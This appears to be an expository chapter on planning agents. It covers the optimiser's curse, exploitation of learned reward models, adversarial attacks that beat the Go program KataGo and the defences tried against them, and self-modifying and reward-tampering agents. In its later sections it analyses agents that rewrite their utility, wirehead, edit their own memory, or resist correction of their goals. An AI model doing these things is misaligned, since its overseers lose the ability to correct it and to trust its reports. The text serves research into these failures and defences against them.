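Estimates from an earlier search can remain valid even in an agent that learns. ρUCT, the planner in the approximation of AIXI, updates its model during each simulation, so the branch below a percept already reflects what the agent would learn from that percept. There is a small problem with the horizon, because if the agent always looks ten steps ahead, the old branch ends one step earlier than the new search should.

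After retraining, the old averages come from a model the program no longer uses. Suppose a node has an average of 0.7 from 100 simulations, but its true value under the new model is 0.4. Even if every new simulation returns 0.4, it takes 500 of them to bring the average down to 0.45. Discarding the branch may take less computation. A designer can also keep the old value as a temporary guide and gradually give more weight to the new simulations.

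Changes in the environment itself are harder to handle, because old observations may mislead the agent about the new conditions. The approximation of AIXI predicts each bit from the counts of earlier zeros and ones in the same context. If a context has produced 100 zeros and then produces only ones, the estimated probability of a 1 reaches one half only after 100 ones. An agent whose hypotheses include a sudden change, with a probability of 0.001 at each step, would consider a change more likely than not after two ones. AIXI's mixture contains programs whose rules change at some point, so AIXI treats a changing world as one of its fixed hypotheses.

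A search that samples every future from today's model also overestimates how far ahead it can predict. If the environment has a 5 per cent chance of changing at each step, only about 36 per cent of twenty-step plans will finish before it changes. When a change makes the rest of a plan worthless, the agent should multiply later rewards by 0.95 for each step. Lattimore and Hutter mention a similar justification for geometric discounting, based on a constant chance of death. A discount factor may therefore express doubt about the model, in which case a designer should revise the factor when the model improves, even though the goal is the same.

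The table sets out what each account of utility holds fixed when the agent, or an observer, revises a model.

| Account of utility | What stays fixed | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward, as in AIXI | The rule for adding up rewards | The probabilities of future rewards, and what a reward indicates if someone replaces the device that sends it |
| A function of the history | The score for each sequence of actions and observations, as long as the sensors stay the same | The probabilities of those sequences |
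| A function of every possible program, as in Mennen's version | The score for each program | The weights of the programs |
| A function of the most probable model, as in Hibbard's version | The designer's description | The model, the part of it that fits the description, and therefore the utility |
| Utilities of events, as Demski proposes | The requirement that the utilities fit together | The list of events, their probabilities and their utilities |
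| A learned estimate | The rewards or human judgements it learns from, as long as people keep supplying them | The estimate and the internal states to which it applies |
| A preferred prediction | The preferred distribution C, unless the agent learns it | The forecast for each plan, and C if the agent learns it |
| An observer's description | The behaviour observed so far | The goals and beliefs that the observer uses to explain it |

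## When the predicted score and the real result come apart

An agent that plans by prediction has to choose a plan before it can see the results, so it compares forecasts. One objection is that the agent maximises its prediction of utility rather than utility itself, and that an opponent who knows how the prediction goes wrong can lead it into checkmate. The usual reply, that every agent has to act on its expectations, is true but doesn't establish how far the chosen plan's forecast will be from its real result.

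### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

Suppose an agent compares ten plans that are all worth 0. Its estimate of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, so on average it expects 1.54 but gets 0. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest favours plans whose errors happen to be positive.

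More computation helps if the errors come from random sampling. With 100 times as many simulations per plan, the standard error falls to 0.1, and the winner looks worth only 0.15. But if the score itself is wrong, for example because a value network overrates a certain kind of position, evaluating the same plan again gives the same wrong number. More search then only adds candidates, and the best of 100 worthless plans looks worth 2.51, while the best of 1,000 looks worth 3.24.

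Searching more plans can lead to a better choice even though it makes the forecast more inflated. Suppose the plans' real values also vary, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan that looks best out of ten has a predicted value of 2.18 and a real value of 1.09. With 1,000 plans, those averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29.

More search does harm when the score is least reliable for bad plans. Suppose the agent has one familiar plan, worth 1, which it scores correctly. It also considers some strange plans, each worth −1, which it scores with a standard error of 1.

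| Strange plans considered | Average score of the chosen plan | Average real value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1.52 | −0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | −1.00 |

The predicted score rises with every row while the real result falls.

Millidge argues that something like this happens whenever an agent plans with a learned reward model. In his account, the planner acts as an adversary to the reward model because it searches for inputs that the model scores highly, even if the scores are wrong. Finding a strange situation that the model overrates is often easier than doing the task. Millidge calls exploiting these errors a subtler form of wireheading, the term for an agent stimulating its own reward signal.

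He adds that a planner puts the same pressure on a learned world model, even if the planner's utility function is perfect. For example, suppose a robot's model is accurate except that it predicts the robot can walk through one particular wall. A robot that wanders at random will seldom run into that wall, but a planner that looks for the shortest route will choose the path through it whenever the wall lies between the robot and its goal.

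### What better models and caution can repair

In principle, an agent can correct for its optimism. If it knows that plans are typically worth 0 and that its estimates are noisy, it should move every high estimate towards 0 before comparing them. AIXI does the equivalent because each of its forecasts is an average over the whole universal mixture. If we drew environments at random from AIXI's prior, its rewards would match its forecasts on average, even though it always picks the plan with the highest forecast. But AIXI acts in a single environment, where a dogmatic prior can make its forecasts very misleading.

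A more accurate score also helps. In the example with strange plans, halving the standard error means a strange plan scores higher than the familiar one only if its error exceeds four standard errors. Even with 1,000 strange plans, at least one of them does so just 3 per cent of the time, and the average real result is 0.94.

A designer who can't improve the score can penalise unfamiliar plans. Subtracting two standard errors from every estimate has the same effect here as halving the error. But the protection weakens as the agent searches more plans. With 100,000 strange plans, at least one gets past the penalty 96 per cent of the time. The penalty would also make the agent reject a strange plan worth 2.5, even if it had scored that plan correctly.

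In AlphaZero and MuZero, the prior policy imposes a penalty of this kind, but the penalty shrinks as the number of simulations grows.

Millidge suggests that an agent should also learn how uncertain its reward model is. In very unfamiliar situations, a well-calibrated model would be so uncertain that the agent would have almost no preference between actions. He thinks this is almost certainly safe. That seems too optimistic for a robot holding something fragile, since random actions can do damage. A default action that the designer has checked, such as stopping, would be safer.

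Experience can also correct errors. The robot that walks into the wall learns that the wall is solid, as long as it survives and keeps learning. A program that plays millions of games against itself should find its own mistakes this way. Go looks like an ideal case because its rules are exact and every game has a definite winner.

### Go programs that are sure they are winning

KataGo is the strongest Go program whose code and networks are public. Like AlphaZero, it learns by playing against itself and chooses moves with a tree search guided by policy and value networks. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it.

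Their adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves, so that they would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. In an adversary's tree search, the opponent's replies came from KataGo's policy network. The researchers could get the network's output for any position, but they didn't use its weights. Training began against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, which then got more and more time to search.

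The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against this protected version, using about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The table shows how often the adversary beat the ordinary version of KataGo, which doesn't have the rule about passing. A visit is roughly one simulation in the tree search.

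| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits per move and loses to human amateurs.

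The cause is a large error in the value network. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then suddenly changed to a likely loss, often just one move before the capture. KataGo's simulations follow the true rules, and it scores finished games correctly. But most simulations stop before the end of the game and use the network's estimate instead, so they predict a win unless they reach the capture. Shah and colleagues' analysis of tree search gives reason to expect this, because errors at the leaves can persist at the root however many simulations the program runs.

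More search made KataGo harder to beat because a deeper search in Go can reach the capture itself, where the exact rules replace the network's estimate. In the example with strange plans, more search made the results worse, since the agent could only apply the same faulty score to more plans. A robot that plans with a learned model and a learned utility can't reach an exact result however much it simulates.

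KataGo's losses are only indirect evidence for Millidge's claim, because a trained opponent found the weakness rather than KataGo's own search. But they count against another of his arguments. He expects a planner that exploits errors in its utility model to take incoherent actions, fitted to noise, and so to be less dangerous than one that competently pursues an alien goal. KataGo's error, however, is systematic. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the method from the adversary's games and used it unaided to beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. He also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. An agent whose search found such a regular error could also behave in a regular, seemingly purposeful way.

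### Defences that stop only the last attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved networks, and it won 47 per cent of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using 4,096 visits.

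Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again after more training, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained adversaries against each defended program. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the institute FAR.AI.

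| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries won by capturing rings, though the size of the ring and the stones inside it varied. People barely notice these variations and can defend against them just as easily. The defended networks had evidently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An adversary that exploited it won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

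After the nine rounds of training, KataGo reliably beat the earlier adversaries when it had at least a little time to search. A fresh adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing in the experiment as learning to resist them, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

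The transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent that builds rings on purpose, so training may never correct how it evaluates them. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while people attack it.

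Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternate convolutional and transformer layers in one network and compare it with a purely convolutional network trained on the same million human games. On 24 games by the original ring adversary, their network lowered what they call the attack probability from 70 to 24 per cent. This network judges rings better, but the games came from a known attack. Tseng and colleagues' defences also did well against known attacks, and a newly trained adversary would be a harder test.

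### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

In Go, the program had the right utility but estimated it wrongly. A different mismatch arises if an agent can change its utility function, since an outcome that scores high under the new function may have no value under the old one.

Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter study agents whose actions each have two parts, one that affects the world and one that sets the agent's utility function or policy for the next step. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a single policy already specifies how the agent responds to everything it might observe. They measure an agent's performance by its expected utility under its original utility function, and compare three ways of scoring the future.

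Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a program. It finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1, whatever happens, by typing a command. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 for each game it wins, wins 60 per cent of its games when it tries and 10 per cent when it doesn't, and has a discount factor of 0.9 per game. It can play the current game properly and also enter the command, which affects its play only from the next game.

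| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of entering the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have after each game | Its present one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one the change would give it | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command because the new function will count every game as a success, including the current one. This gives the plan a score of 10, the highest possible with this discount factor. The agent would enter the command even if it correctly predicted how badly it would play afterwards, because the new function's value doesn't depend on how well the agent plays. Everitt and his co-authors warn that, in the worst case, such an agent then tries only to survive so that it can keep receiving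 its score.

The ignorant agent scores later games by its current utility function, but it assumes that it will keep playing as it does now. It therefore predicts the same score whether or not it enters the command, so it may enter it by accident. It keeps its goal only if it happens to break the tie the other way.

Only the realistic agent keeps its goal in order to avoid playing worse chess. It predicts that without the goal its future self would have no reason to win, and it evaluates the resulting losses with its current utility function. The 2016 paper proves that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches. The proof goes step by step. If a new policy would act badly after some percept the agent considers possible, adopting it would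 lower expected utility as measured by the original function, so the agent doesn't adopt it.

The theorem allows the agent to change its own code, for example by installing a faster version of its program that chooses equally good moves. The designer therefore doesn't need to write a rule against self-modification and then list the exceptions.

### What the proofs assume

Hibbard had already proved a similar result in 2012. His agent chooses its action and next policy together, picking the pair with the highest expected utility. Switching to another policy could be strictly better only if the new policy did better after some later percept. But at that point the old policy already chooses the best available pair, so the switch can't be an improvement.

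The proof assumes a constant discount factor, a program closed to the environment, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Under the last assumption, the agent keeps its current policy whenever a change would be equally good, which would also stop the ignorant agent from damaging itself. Everitt and his co-authors drop this assumption for realistic agents and show that every best policy is safe, whereas Hibbard shows only that a safe one exists.

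Both results fail if others can respond to the agent's choice of goal. Suppose someone who can read the chess agent's program offers to win its next 1,000 games on its behalf if it adopts a different utility function. The agent does better by its current utility function if it accepts.

Hibbard explains that his result still allows the agent to improve its model. An agent can't judge a better model using the old one's predictions, so it learns the better model from its history. His agent already does this at every step.

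Designers also don't always want an agent to keep its original goal. If the utility function contains a mistake, a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct it, because the correction makes the future worse as measured by the current function. If the designer intended the utility function to change as the agent learns from people, the agent has a reason to turn that learning off. It may also stop taking the random exploratory actions its designer built in, since these usually lower expected utility.

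### Tampering with the reward, its inputs and beliefs

A realistic chess agent won't reprogram its utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out the agent reprogramming the chessboard to report false wins. Ring and Orseau's delusion box gives an agent this kind of control over its percepts, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to gain such control.

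In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse how an agent might alter either the function that calculates its reward or the information that function receives. They ask when tampering becomes an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues because it helps with its main goal. They use causal influence diagrams, which have an arrow from each decision or event to whatever it directly affects. Tampering with a variable can help the agent only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that variable to its utility.

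*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that summarises this work, describes a grid world in which the agent can change its reward function by stepping on a tile that switches a parameter between −1 and +1. Suppose the parameter is the reward for breaking a vase, and the designer has set it to −1. If the agent scores the future by the parameter's future setting, it can step on the tile and expect a reward of 10 for breaking ten vases. If it scores the future by the present setting, the same plan is worth −10, and stepping on the tile gains nothing. Scoring by the present setting removes the arrow from the later parameter to the utility in the causal diagram. The realistic agent's rule does the same for a whole utility function.

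A reward function that never changes doesn't help if the agent can feed it false information. The designer then has to score something that false information can't improve, such as the modelled state of the room instead of the latest camera image. According to the survey, the proposed solutions all remove causal links that would make tampering useful, but they differ in whether they score observed or hidden variables. It also notes that agents with learned rewards can tamper by influencing the people whose judgements train the reward model. Everitt and colleagues conclude that their design principles together can remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward function or the function's inputs.

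An agent that scores the world as its model describes it may have a reason to tamper with the model. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a room is tidy. It can look at the room, clean it to raise the probability to 0.8, or edit its own memory so that it will be certain the room is tidy. If it scores each action by what it will believe afterwards, the edit scores highest, at 1. If it instead uses its present model to predict whether the room will be tidy, the edit scores only 0.5 because it doesn't change the room, and the robot chooses cleaning, which scores 0.8.

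Looking is worth 0.5 under either rule, because a real observation leaves the probability unchanged on average. An edit that is certain to raise the probability is therefore not evidence about the room. So the robot can keep learning and still have no reason to deceive itself, as long as it judges its plans by its present model and updates that model only on what it observes.

But the robot has to recognise that an action will change its utility function. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter assume that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and describe learning this as an open problem. If the robot's model predicts that a command will only clean up old files, but the command also rewrites the robot's utility function, a realistic agent is no safer than an ignorant one. Its protection against tampering depends on predicting the effects of its actions correctly, and a search through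 many plans may find one for which the prediction is wrong.
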